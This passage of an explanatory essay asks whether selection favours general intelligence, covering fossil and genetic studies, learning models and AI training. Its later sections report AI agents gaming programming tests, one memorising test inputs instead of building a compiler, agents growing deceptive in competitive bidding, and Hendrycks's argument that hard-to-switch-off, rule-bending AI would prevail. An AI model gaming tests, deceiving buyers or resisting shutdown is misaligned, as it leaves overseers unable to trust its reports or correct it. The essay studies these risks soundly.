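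Among ancient carnivores, however, species with relatively large brains were much less likely to die out in any given period, although brain size made little difference among the largest tenth of species. The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* reports this finding from the biologist Eric Abelson, who examined 224 carnivore species and the extinctions among them from 40 million to 12,000 years ago.

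*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in more recent times. The researchers compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. The living species had brains 83% larger on average than extinct ones of similar body size. The gap fell to 14% when the researchers allowed for how closely the species were related.

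Abelson had also found that large-brained mammals are more at risk today, and suggests that humans have changed what it takes to survive. That can't be the whole explanation, because humans were already spreading and hunting during the extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied, and the larger-brained species still did better. Perhaps intelligence helps an animal avoid hunters but doesn't help it survive the loss of its forest. The studies also measured different things, since Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues used official ratings of how threatened each species is, not actual extinctions.

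### Genetic scores in humans

Much of the evidence for humans comes from polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up many small genetic differences, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait, such as years of schooling, in a large sample of living people. Researchers can ask whether people with higher scores have more children, or whether average scores have risen over time.

In rich countries over the past century, selection seems to have worked slightly against the scores for education, because people with higher scores have tended to have fewer children. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022) measures selection on 33 scores in 409,629 British people by comparing each person's number of children with the average for people born in the same year. Several of the scores rose or fell by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births,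 though emigration or uneven recruitment into the study could also have caused that.

Such selection may have little visible effect. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) points out that women in Europe and the United States began having children later in the second half of the twentieth century, even though selection strongly favoured an early start. Culture and economics changed their behaviour much faster than selection could.

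Ancient DNA suggests that selection once worked in the opposite direction. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports that a genetic score for general cognition rose substantially across 3,244 people who lived in West Eurasia between 18,775 and 150 years ago. But migration can also raise an average score. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (2024) links the height difference between northern and southern Europe to different amounts of steppe ancestry, not to selection.

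The evidence is also geographically narrow. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) note in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* that such research has largely been limited to Europe. One of the newest large studies, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), covers the same part of the world.

These scores predict, rather loosely, how living people do in school or on tests, and none of them measures intelligence. In *The Bell Curve Revisited* (2016), an early education score explained only about 3% of the variation in years of schooling among 8,851 Americans, and schooling depends on money, health, persistence and the law as well as ability. The score's effect was about a third smaller for Americans born in 1955 than for those born in 1919. Since the same genes can matter less for schooling within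 36 years in one country, nobody can say with confidence how they affected farmers 5,000 years ago.

### Klotz's case against general intelligence

These comparisons all involve fairly modest differences in ability. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that nobody has shown human-level general intelligence to be good for survival in the long run.

Klotz measures success by persistence, or how long a lineage lasts, because this measure does not favour clever species from the start. Cyanobacteria have existed for about 3 billion years and horseshoe crabs for 450 million, but *Homo sapiens* for only about 300,000. The mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs spared animals that were small, ate many kinds of food, or lived in burrows or water. Klotz adds that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species using it, such as nuclear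 war and engineered pandemics, and calls this the "existential risk paradox". Klotz concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is unknown and may be negative, and sees this as a reason for caution about building it into machines.

The comparison with ancient lineages suffers from survivorship bias because it includes only lineages that lasted. Klotz admits this but replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted extraordinarily long and no intelligent one has. That reply fails because we could see the same pattern even if intelligence helped lineages survive. If 10,000 simple lineages each had a 0.1% chance of lasting 400 million years and a single intelligent lineage had a 1% chance, we should expect ten simple survivors and, 99 times in 100, no intelligent one, even though intelligence made survival ten times as likely. To find out whether intelligence helps, we have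 to compare the rates at which the two kinds die out. The fossil studies do this for brain size, and in those studies larger brains were associated with survival.

Mass extinctions are also a weak test of whether intelligence helps animals survive. No animal alive when the asteroid struck could have seen it coming or stored food for the years afterwards. Klotz accepts that a more advanced intelligence might have done better, but calls this speculation.

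It is also unfair to compare a broad group with one young species. Cyanobacteria are a vast group, and the figure for horseshoe crabs covers several genera. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so *Homo sapiens* has not yet had time to do better or worse than average. In another sense, all living things are equally old, since their ancestry goes back unbroken to the origin of life. Biologists call a species young when its lineage has recently changed enough to need a new name, so lasting a long time partly means continuing to look the same.

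Persistence is a reasonable thing to care about, but selection within a species rewards current reproduction. In the replicator equation, a type spreads if it leaves more copies than average now, whatever happens to its descendants in a million years. If intelligence helps individuals but endangers the species, selection could keep favouring it until the species dies out. Klotz also distinguishes what is good for an individual from what is good for a lineage.

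### How much self-made risk is too much?

The argument that intelligent species create their own risks is harder to dismiss. A species that can expect to last a million years has about a 0.01% chance of dying out in any given century. Intelligence that removed every natural danger would still shorten the species' expected life if it permanently added a risk of more than 0.01% per century. Many people would put the risk from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases well above that. A lasting risk of 0.1% per century would cut the species' expected life to about 100,000 years.

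The answer changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose a species has a 10% chance of destroying itself in one dangerous century, but if it survives, it learns enough to permanently halve its natural risk of extinction. Its expected life is then about 1.8 million years, longer than it would have been without intelligence.

Nobody can tell from a single example which of these cases is closer to the truth. Klotz points out that humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons, and suggests that any generally intelligent species might follow a similar course. But one history cannot show how much of the danger comes from intelligence itself and how much from other factors, such as rivalry between states. Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, might count as a second example. But if *Homo sapiens* helped cause their extinction about 40,000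 years ago, it is poor evidence that intelligent species destroy themselves.

Humans may not be the first organisms to endanger themselves. Cyanobacteria released oxygen into the air, and some geologists think this set off an ice age that froze nearly the whole planet.

### Human numbers and spread

By other measures, humans have done extraordinarily well. According to Klotz, the population has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion today, spread across every continent. Fitness is a rate of copying, so growth in numbers is closer than age to what selection favors. Some competitors of the human lineage did badly even before this growth. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) examined fossils from the last four million years and found that extinction rates among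 large carnivores rose along with the brain size of human ancestors and their relatives, and also with changes in vegetation.

It is less clear how much of this growth is due to intelligence alone. The British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* reports that larger-brained mammals tend to live at lower densities than smaller-brained ones. Our own species was still scarce after more than three quarters of its history. Most of the increase came in the last 10,000 years, after people had taken up farming and built up knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone.

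## When does selection favour general ability over fixed or narrow skill?

The pheasants that were slow to relearn may have survived because the farm's feeders were so dependable that a fixed habit worked well. A simple condition shows how dependable the environment has to be for that. Suppose only one of two foods is safe. An animal with an inborn preference picks the safe one with probability $p$. A learner picks it with probability $r$, but loses $c$ in time or energy while finding out. If a safe meal is worth 1 and a poisonous one 0, selection favours the learner when

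$$r - c > p$$

With $r = 0.95$ and $c = 0.1$, the learner's payoff is 0.85. It will replace animals whose inborn preference is right 80% of the time but be replaced by those whose preference is right 90% of the time, even though it makes half as many mistakes as they do.

### Change can help or hurt a learner

Change can favour learning, as biologists have long held, but *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (2016) points out that it can also select against learning. If the safe food changes between generations, inherited preferences are often wrong, so $p$ falls and learning becomes more worthwhile. If it changes within an animal's lifetime, what the animal has learned goes out of date, so $r$ falls too.

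For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the two foods swap after the learner has made up its mind. It then eats the safe one with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$$

The second term covers learners that were wrong until the swap made them right. Subtracting $c$ reduces the payoff to 0.67, which no longer beats a preference that is right 80% of the time.

*Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) tested this idea on fruit flies. Over 30 generations, the experiment varied how reliably a fly's experience showed it the best choice ($r$) and how consistently the same choice was best ($p$). Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports that the combination of the two variables determined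 which happened. By this standard, alternating the bitter fruit, as Mery and Kawecki had done, strongly favours learning, because an inborn preference is then right only half the time.

Dunlap-Lehtilä describes a second experiment, which varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the reverse. So even when selection favours learning, it may favour learning about one kind of cue rather than a general ability to learn.

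Such experiments are rare. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, warn that theorists define "change" in quite different ways, which makes their models hard to compare. Simulations can keep the definition fixed. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated populations of 1,000 foragers, each with a small neural network that predicted the quality of food from a cue such as its colour. Each forager spent the first part of its life learning and the rest eating, so more learning left less time to eat.

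Learning evolved readily, but was less likely to when the environment was nearly constant or lives were short. Twenty lessons take up 4% of a 500-step life but 40% of a 50-step life. Once learning had evolved, how often the environment changed had surprisingly little effect on how long the foragers spent learning.

The size of $c$ in real animals is less clear. The flies bred for better learning had weaker larvae, but *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* notes that most studies have found no penalty for plasticity, the broader ability to adjust to conditions. The same paper points out that misleading cues can have the same effect as a penalty. In the condition above, lowering $r$ by 0.1 hurts the learner as much as raising $c$ by 0.1.

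### Good and bad generations

The condition compares average payoffs. That works when individuals in the same generation face different environments, but it can mislead when the whole generation shares a good or bad one. Suppose good and bad generations alternate, and a specialist's numbers multiply by 1.6 in good ones and by 0.5 in bad ones, an average factor of 1.05. A generalist's numbers multiply by 1.0 in every generation.

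The specialist has the better average, yet it dies out. Over each pair of generations its numbers multiply by $1.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, so after 20 generations 1,000 specialists have become about 107, while 1,000 generalists are still 1,000. Growth over $T$ generations depends on the geometric mean of the factors $f_1, \dots, f_T$:

$$G = (f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_T)^{1/T}$$

For the specialist, $G$ is about 0.89. With these factors, about 60% of generations would have to be good for its numbers to hold steady. A plain average worked in the replicator equation because the payoffs there are continuous growth rates, which add up over time instead of multiplying.

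The result is different if good and bad conditions occur side by side. If half the specialists in every generation live in good places and half in bad ones, and their young spread evenly across both, their number grows by 5% per generation. After 20 generations, 1,000 specialists have become about 2,650. Fluctuation therefore helps a generalist only to the extent that it harms all the specialists at once.

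The generalist in this example wins because its results are steady, but learners' results are not always steady. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) cites models of competing companies in which continual adjustment makes a learning company's results more variable, so selection can remove it before its better long-run average matters. The paper also describes a 2001 simulation in which one technology gave a fixed payoff and another started badly but improved with use. The improving technology was better in the long run, but companies that used it tended to fail first, so its share of the population fell.

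### When luck lasts

Luck can also help less capable competitors survive. Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 companies, each equally likely to have a skill of 1 or 0. A company's performance was its skill plus a random amount of luck, fixed when it entered. In each period, new companies replaced the worst-performing 10%.

The share of skilled companies kept rising when luck followed a bell curve. When luck had a long tail, so that extreme good luck was rare but not vanishingly rare, the share rose at first and then fell back almost to 50%, so companies that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than those that had survived 20.

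This happens because a company can last that long only with an extremely high score. With long-tailed luck, anyone lucky enough to score 10 without skill could almost as easily have scored 11, so one extra point from skill makes little difference. For the two kinds of luck in the simulation, the share of skilled companies among those above a given score is:

| Score needed to survive | Bell-curve luck | Long-tailed luck |
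|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

If companies draw new luck in every period, each period is a fresh test of skill, and the skilled share keeps rising even when luck has a long tail. But the skilled share can fall even if luck isn't constant. In another version, where each period's luck was added to all the luck before it, the skilled share eventually fell when selection was harsh enough.

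Skill never becomes a disadvantage in the basic model, because the skilled share falls back towards its starting level but not below it. Average performance also keeps rising. The main harm is that people who study the oldest survivors to learn what ability looks like will draw the wrong conclusions.

### One general method or many separate habits

General ability may take many resources for a single task but few per task when it is used for many. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton formalize this in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, using a model meant to explain altruism and spite. Some players in the model always make the same move in a given game. Others work out the best reply to each opponent, using one number for how much they care about the opponent's payoff.

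Working out a reply reduces a player's fitness by $\varepsilon_R$, and each separate move or number the player has to store reduces it by $\varepsilon_P$. In a single game, selection favours players with the right fixed move if $\varepsilon_R$ is at all positive. Similarly, in Stahl's model, a small penalty for reasoning let habit replace reasoning.

With $K$ games that each need a different move, players with fixed moves lose $K\varepsilon_P$ in total, and those that work out their replies lose $\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_P$. If both do equally well in the games themselves, the general method is cheaper when

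$$\varepsilon_R < (K-1)\,\varepsilon_P$$

For example, if working out replies carries a penalty of 10 and storing each move carries a penalty of 1, separate habits have the lower total penalty for up to 10 games, and the general method has the lower total for 12 or more.

Players with a separate habit for each game may do better than players with one general method, because a habit can suit its game exactly. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated a population playing two games, and the general method took over reliably only when they made $\varepsilon_P$ 100 to 200 times as large as $\varepsilon_R$. Even then, players with a single fixed move for both games won if the games were nearly identical or if one game made up only 0.005% of play.

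DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistically large. They reply that developing a way to reason takes effort only at the start, whereas a player with separate habits must keep spending effort to learn each one and to recognize when it applies. That is plausible for an animal or program that constantly meets new situations, but much less so for one that meets the same two games for life.

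In an interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that an agent in a narrow domain can memorize useful rules. He said it needs something more general when it faces a wide range of environments, has to act over long periods or has little data to learn from.

### Does selection favour seeing the world accurately?

In 2021 Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues published the "fitness beats truth" theorem, which challenges the idea that selection favours accurate perception even in a narrow environment. One might expect it to, because accurate perception seems useful almost everywhere.

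Suppose pools hold between 1 and 8 units of water, all equally likely. Too little or too much is bad for an animal, so the payoffs for 1 to 8 units are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The animal sees only two shades, light and dark, and chooses between two random pools. If light means 5 or more units, the shades correctly show which pools hold more water but don't help the animal choose, because light and dark pools both have an average payoff of 2.5. If light means 3 to 6 units, the average payoff is 3.5 for light pools and 1.5 for dark ones. An animal that picks a light pool whenever it can then averages 3.0, although it can't tell a nearly empty pool from a full one.

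The theorem compares two ways of using perceptions. The "truth" strategy works out which state of the world is most likely, given what the agent perceives, and acts on the payoff of that state. The "fitness-only" strategy acts directly on the expected payoff given what the agent perceives. If there are $|X|$ possible perceptions, the fitness-only strategy drives out the truth strategy in at least this fraction of cases, counted over all possible payoffs and starting probabilities:

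$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

The fraction is 90% for 21 possible perceptions and 99% for 201.

This is weaker evidence against accurate perception than it sounds. The truth strategy considers only the most likely state. An agent that averaged the payoffs across all states, weighted by how likely each state was, would do exactly as well as the fitness-only strategy. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the result also counts every possible assignment of payoffs, including many that no animal will ever meet.

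Marlene Berke and colleagues gave another reply in 2022, arguing that perception that serves many goals without changing to suit each one has to keep more information than any single goal requires. For example, a person may want a stick as firewood one day and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same on both days. In their simulations, the fittest perceptual systems became more accurate as the number of independent goals grew.

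The pools show the same effect. Suppose that half the time the animal needs as much water as possible, so its payoff equals the amount in the pool. Its average payoffs are then:

| Meaning of "light" | Moderate amount is best | More is better | Both equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more units | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 to 6 units | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

The shades that put the pools in order are worse for the first goal alone but better for both goals together. With different payoffs, adding a second goal might not reverse the result, so changing goals favour accuracy but don't guarantee it.

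### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Similarly, in 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must contain a model of that environment. By a model they mean information about how likely each action is to lead to each result.

The proof shows how to extract that model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must pull the lever 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals: having the door open at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. An ideal agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 29 or less and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 30 or more. An observer can work out the 30% from where the agent switches, without looking inside it.

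Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate, $\delta$. For every goal of at most $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The possible error in the extracted model shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an agent that handles goals four times as long must have a model about twice as accurate. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only pursues immediate results need not contain such a model.

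The theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see, and its rules must never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes fatal mistakes.

The theorem limits how far an agent can get with narrow skill. If selection rewards success at many long goals, the survivors must have a model of how their environment works. But a complete model of one environment may be useless in another. The theorem also does not establish whether the agent consults its model when it plans, or whether selection will ever reward so many goals.

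### Easy paths and hard paths

Training a neural network resembles selection in that it keeps changes that improve performance. It usually adjusts the network's settings in small steps, each meant to reduce the error on the training tasks. For any training environment, Ngo asks how much general agents would outperform narrow ones, and whether training can produce the general ones. Even if a general agent would make the fewest errors, training can get stuck at a narrow solution when every small change to that solution increases the error.

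Ngo described two hypotheses in 2020. The "easy paths" hypothesis is that there are many environments where general agents greatly outperform narrow ones and are not very difficult to produce through training. The "hard paths" hypothesis is that such environments are rare, and that most training will produce only narrow skill unless researchers find and include the right special features.

Ngo's main evidence for hard paths was the history of AI. Deep Blue used search and hand-written rules to beat the best human players at chess, and later programs learned to beat the best at Go. None of these programs could do much else, although researchers had once expected that playing either game well would require general intelligence. Greater generality would not have won the Go programs many more games, so their training did not favour it.

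*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) argues more broadly that an agent will keep becoming more general only if it keeps getting new tasks near the limit of what it can do. An agent can learn nothing more from a fixed challenge it has already mastered, and it learns little from one far beyond its ability.

However, they count one model as more general than another only if it reaches a minimum standard on more tasks and does at least as well on every task where the other reaches that standard. By this demanding definition, an agent that gives up some skill at chess to become competent at everything else has not become more general.

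Human evolution shows that an environment nobody designed can produce general intelligence, but it does not show that such environments are common. Only generally intelligent beings can ask how they came to exist, so they will always find that their own ancestors' environment was suitable, however rare such environments are.

Ngo proposed a thought experiment to get around this problem. Suppose animals of every species had as many nerve cells as humans, with no extra weight or need for energy, and their brains evolved for a hundred million years. Ngo expected that most species would never discover scientific laws, because many animals live alone, can't handle tools or have little use for language. If so, extra nerve cells lead to general intelligence only in special conditions, even when they add no weight and need no extra energy. But this is a guess, and nobody can run the experiment.

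### The objection from language models

Language models are the strongest evidence for easy paths, the idea that many training environments can lead to general intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned mainly by predicting the next piece of text, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was a reason to think the choice of environment mattered less than expected, but suspected that training on text alone might not produce real reasoning.

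Language models have since become far better at reasoning, so the narrow results from chess and Go were a poor guide to what other training could achieve. This does not show that the environment is unimportant, because human text is itself a highly varied environment. It contains knowledge and methods of reasoning that took people thousands of years to develop. Models can also benefit from language without first inventing it, which human ancestors had to do. Developers now also reward models for correct answers in mathematics, programming and other fields, so the models' reasoning no longer comes from predicting text alone.

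Ngo also distinguishes between training a system on each task it will do and relying on skills learned on some tasks to carry over to new ones. Developers can train a system on millions of games of chess, but not on millions of complete careers running a company. People rely heavily on carrying skills over, for instance in advanced mathematics, which their ancestors did not evolve to do.

A system that is good at a thousand tasks because it practised all of them may still fail at the next one, so general intelligence requires skills that transfer to new tasks. Training cannot reward transfer directly, because it measures errors only on the tasks it includes. A network that has memorized the answers to those tasks gets the same score as one that has found a general method for producing them.

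When a general method and a set of memorized answers perform equally well, selection between them depends on something else. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that developers often penalize complexity during training, and that neural networks may have a built-in bias towards simple solutions. Both would favour one general method over many memorized answers. Ngo expected such pressure to help, but thought researchers had little idea whether it could make a hard path easy.

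### When training produces internal search

A network can handle unfamiliar situations by searching through possible actions for one that serves a goal. In 2019 the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered when training would produce a network that does this instead of following fixed rules. They called such a network a "mesa-optimizer".

They illustrated one condition, varied situations, with a rough model. Suppose training has a fixed amount of effort, $P$, to spend. It spends $x$ on building a search procedure that works in every situation, which improves performance in each one by $f(x)$. It divides the rest among rules for $N$ separate situations. The improvement per situation is

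$$\frac{P-x}{N} + f(x)$$

Suppose that $P = 100$ and $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$, so that each further unit spent on search helps less than the one before. The best division of effort is then:

| Number of situations | Effort spent on search | Improvement per situation | Improvement with rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 25 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 5 |

Search is barely worth building when there are two situations, but with 20 it is worth putting all the effort into search, because dividing that effort among fixed rules for so many situations would leave very little for each.

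Hubinger and colleagues also expected search to be more likely when the network is large enough to contain it, when training can reach it through gradual improvements, and when training favours compact solutions. Compactness matters because a short search procedure can replace a very long list of rules.

Other conditions favour rules over search. Search takes time, so a penalty for slow answers makes it less likely. Developers can also supply a search procedure, which leaves the network less to gain from developing its own. Ngo told Filan that one such procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in advance, seems very hard for a network to learn, so developers have good reason to build it in where they can.

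Internal search would not by itself make a network generally intelligent, as Deep Blue's 200 million chess positions a second show.

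## How does selection act on artificial agents?

Training is the first of several processes that determine which AI systems people use. Developers then decide which trained models to keep, and customers decide which ones to pay for. Each process rewards something different, so a system can do well in one and badly in another.

### Training, testing and the market

The small steps in which training adjusts a model usually follow a rule called gradient descent. If $\theta$ stands for the model's settings, which are billions of numbers, and the loss $L(\theta)$ for its error on the training tasks, each step replaces $\theta$ with

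$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient, $\nabla L$, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so moving the opposite way reduces it. The step size, $\eta$, is small. Suppose a model has a single number, currently 1, and its loss is the square of that number's distance from 3. The gradient is then −4, so with a step size of 0.1 the number becomes 1.4 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56.

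Gradient descent is selection only in a loose sense, because it changes one model instead of choosing among rivals. The replicator equation describes only changes in the shares of types that already exist, whereas gradient descent can reach settings that no earlier model had. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) gives another reason to doubt the comparison with evolution. A model keeps the result of every training step, whereas an animal goes through billions of steps of learning that are lost when it dies. Evolution shifts the balance of inherited traits only slightly each generation.

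Gradient descent selects only for low loss on the training tasks, and it does not fully achieve even that. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that trained models always deviate from their stated objective because the network can't represent the ideal solution exactly, the data are only a sample, and training rarely finds the best settings available.

Developers compare far fewer candidates, usually by their test results. A new model inherits data, code, methods and sometimes settings from earlier ones. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems, unlike animals, could pass on traits they acquire and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. But choosing by test results encourages developers to prepare models for the tests. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, laboratories can't train on the test questions,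 but they commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks almost identical.

Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that markets can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Products vary, new ones descend from old ones, and purchases determine which lines continue. Inheritance is much less orderly than in most animals, though, because a company can copy a good idea from any rival. Customers also care about price, speed and trust as well as ability.

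| Process | What varies | What carries over | What chooses | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Settings of one model | The adjusted settings | An automatic rule | Lower error in training |
| Developers' choices | Candidate models | Data, code, methods, sometimes settings | People comparing results | Mainly test scores |
| Customers' choices | Products on sale | Whatever sellers keep or copy | Buyers | Price, speed, trust and ability |
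| Natural selection | Inherited traits | Mostly genes | Nobody | Surviving offspring |

### Will competition favour selfish AI?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will favour selfish AI agents, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they have any intentions.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems seem likely to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI will tend to beat those that don't, so people will supervise it less and less. Agents with looser rules will do better, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. An agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Since AI generations can be very short, this could happen quickly.

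The argument that looser rules help an agent resembles the imitation argument, except that the extra options come from permission rather than ability. It has the same weakness, because extra options may not help an agent when others react to it for having them. Customers can avoid an agent they know will break the law, much as Dai's normal players shunned the smart ones. Looser rules therefore help mainly where nobody can tell which rules an agent follows.

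Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support the conclusion. Dog breeding meets all of them, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. They argue that selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody with foresight chooses which individuals reproduce. People choose which AI systems to build and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

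Boudry and Friederich also argue that fierce commercial competition can make a technology safer. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers care about safety. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its workings are obscure, but point out that breeders produced docile dogs without knowing anything about DNA. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

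The comparison with air travel works best where buyers can see the harm. A plane crash is public, but someone who asks an AI system for legal advice may never learn that the advice was bad. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. That is a fair reply if the AI is scheming, but selection can favour deception even when no AI schemes. If two systems look equally helpful and only one is, buyers who can't tell them apart will choose the cheaper one, which is often the one that only looks helpful.

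*Evolving Deception* (2026) offers some evidence that selection can reward agents for something other than general intelligence. Agents based on six language models revised their own strategies as they competed for bids in 50 scenarios. They became more deceptive, even where honest strategies could still have worked, and won bids without becoming any more able.

People who direct selection can also get traits they never chose. For example, the flies that Mery and Kawecki bred for learning had weak larvae. A breeder's good intentions therefore don't rule out unwanted traits, but it is not clear that those traits will include a drive for power.

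Müller, Steels and Szathmáry agree with their critic Boudry that AI systems which copied themselves without human supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close that is. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry said they overstated how near the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. That principle is a good reason to keep control over the copying of AI systems, but it isn't evidence that they are about to escape that control.

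### How a more capable agent can do worse work

When developers select agents by a proxy such as a test score, a more capable agent can score higher and be less useful. Suppose two agents each have ten hours to write a program, and the developer keeps the agent whose program scores higher on a set of tests. The simple agent gains 6 points per hour by writing the program properly. The capable agent can gain 8 points per hour that way, but it has noticed that it can gain 9 by storing the expected answers, which produces nothing useful.

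| Agent | Test score | Real usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60 | 60 |
| Capable, working honestly | 80 | 80 |
| Capable, storing answers | 90 | 0 |

Selection by test score keeps the agent that stores answers, because it scores highest of the three. The capable agent would also have been the developer's best choice if it had aimed to write a working program. The simple agent does better real work only because it never found the shortcut.

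Checking for cheating can make honest work score better on average. If a cheating agent scores 90 when undetected and 0 when caught, and the chance of catching it is $q$, its expected score is $90(1-q)$. A capable agent that earns 80 points honestly does better than this once $q$ is above 1/9, or about 11%. If the task were so hard that the capable agent could earn only 40 points honestly, the developer would have to catch more than 5/9 of cheats, or about 56%.

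Greater ability therefore helps an agent find shortcuts, but it also raises the score the agent can get without them.

### Do more capable models game their tests more?

A system is reward hacking when it gets a high score without doing the task that the score is meant to reward. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this with 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a simple data format to an entire operating system kernel. Agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the written instructions required. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and a hidden one might check that it can join them, group the results and filter the groups. The study measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates.

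Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied. More capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, though even the best had some. The gaps were larger on longer tasks. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those above 25,000 lines. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

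Some of this was blatant cheating. One agent that was supposed to build a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, instead wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But an agent that honestly tried to make the features work together and failed would also have a gap. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, so the larger gaps of weaker models may partly reflect incompetence. The difference hardly matters to a developer who sees only the visible tests, because either program passes them and then fails in use.

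In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% of tasks and never used an exploit, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview succeeded at 76.1% and used one 0.8% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. Most of the differences between models are too small to establish a trend, and a model's developer and training may affect exploit use as much as its ability does.

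*EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models gamed programming tests less as they became more capable. But OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 did so at a higher rate on problems with ambiguous instructions. *EvilGenie* also warns that a fixed set of problems gets easier for each new model. A model that no longer needs to cheat on these problems might still cheat on harder ones.

That warning fits the pattern in SpecBench, where longer tasks produced larger gaps, but harder tasks can also be harder to cheat on. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, and then tested them on unfamiliar programming problems. On the harder set, up to 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, a lower rate than on an easier set. The models apparently found it more difficult to cheat successfully on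 the harder problems, though stronger models might not.

A short test may also miss gaming that appears later. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in text games and let each model play a series of them. Models often won and lost several games before they found a loophole, but once they used one, they almost always did so again.

On tasks of a given difficulty, gaming often falls as models become more capable, and measurements so far do not show it rising steadily with capability. The decline may not last as developers give more capable models longer tasks that are harder to check.

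### What happens when thinking has a price?

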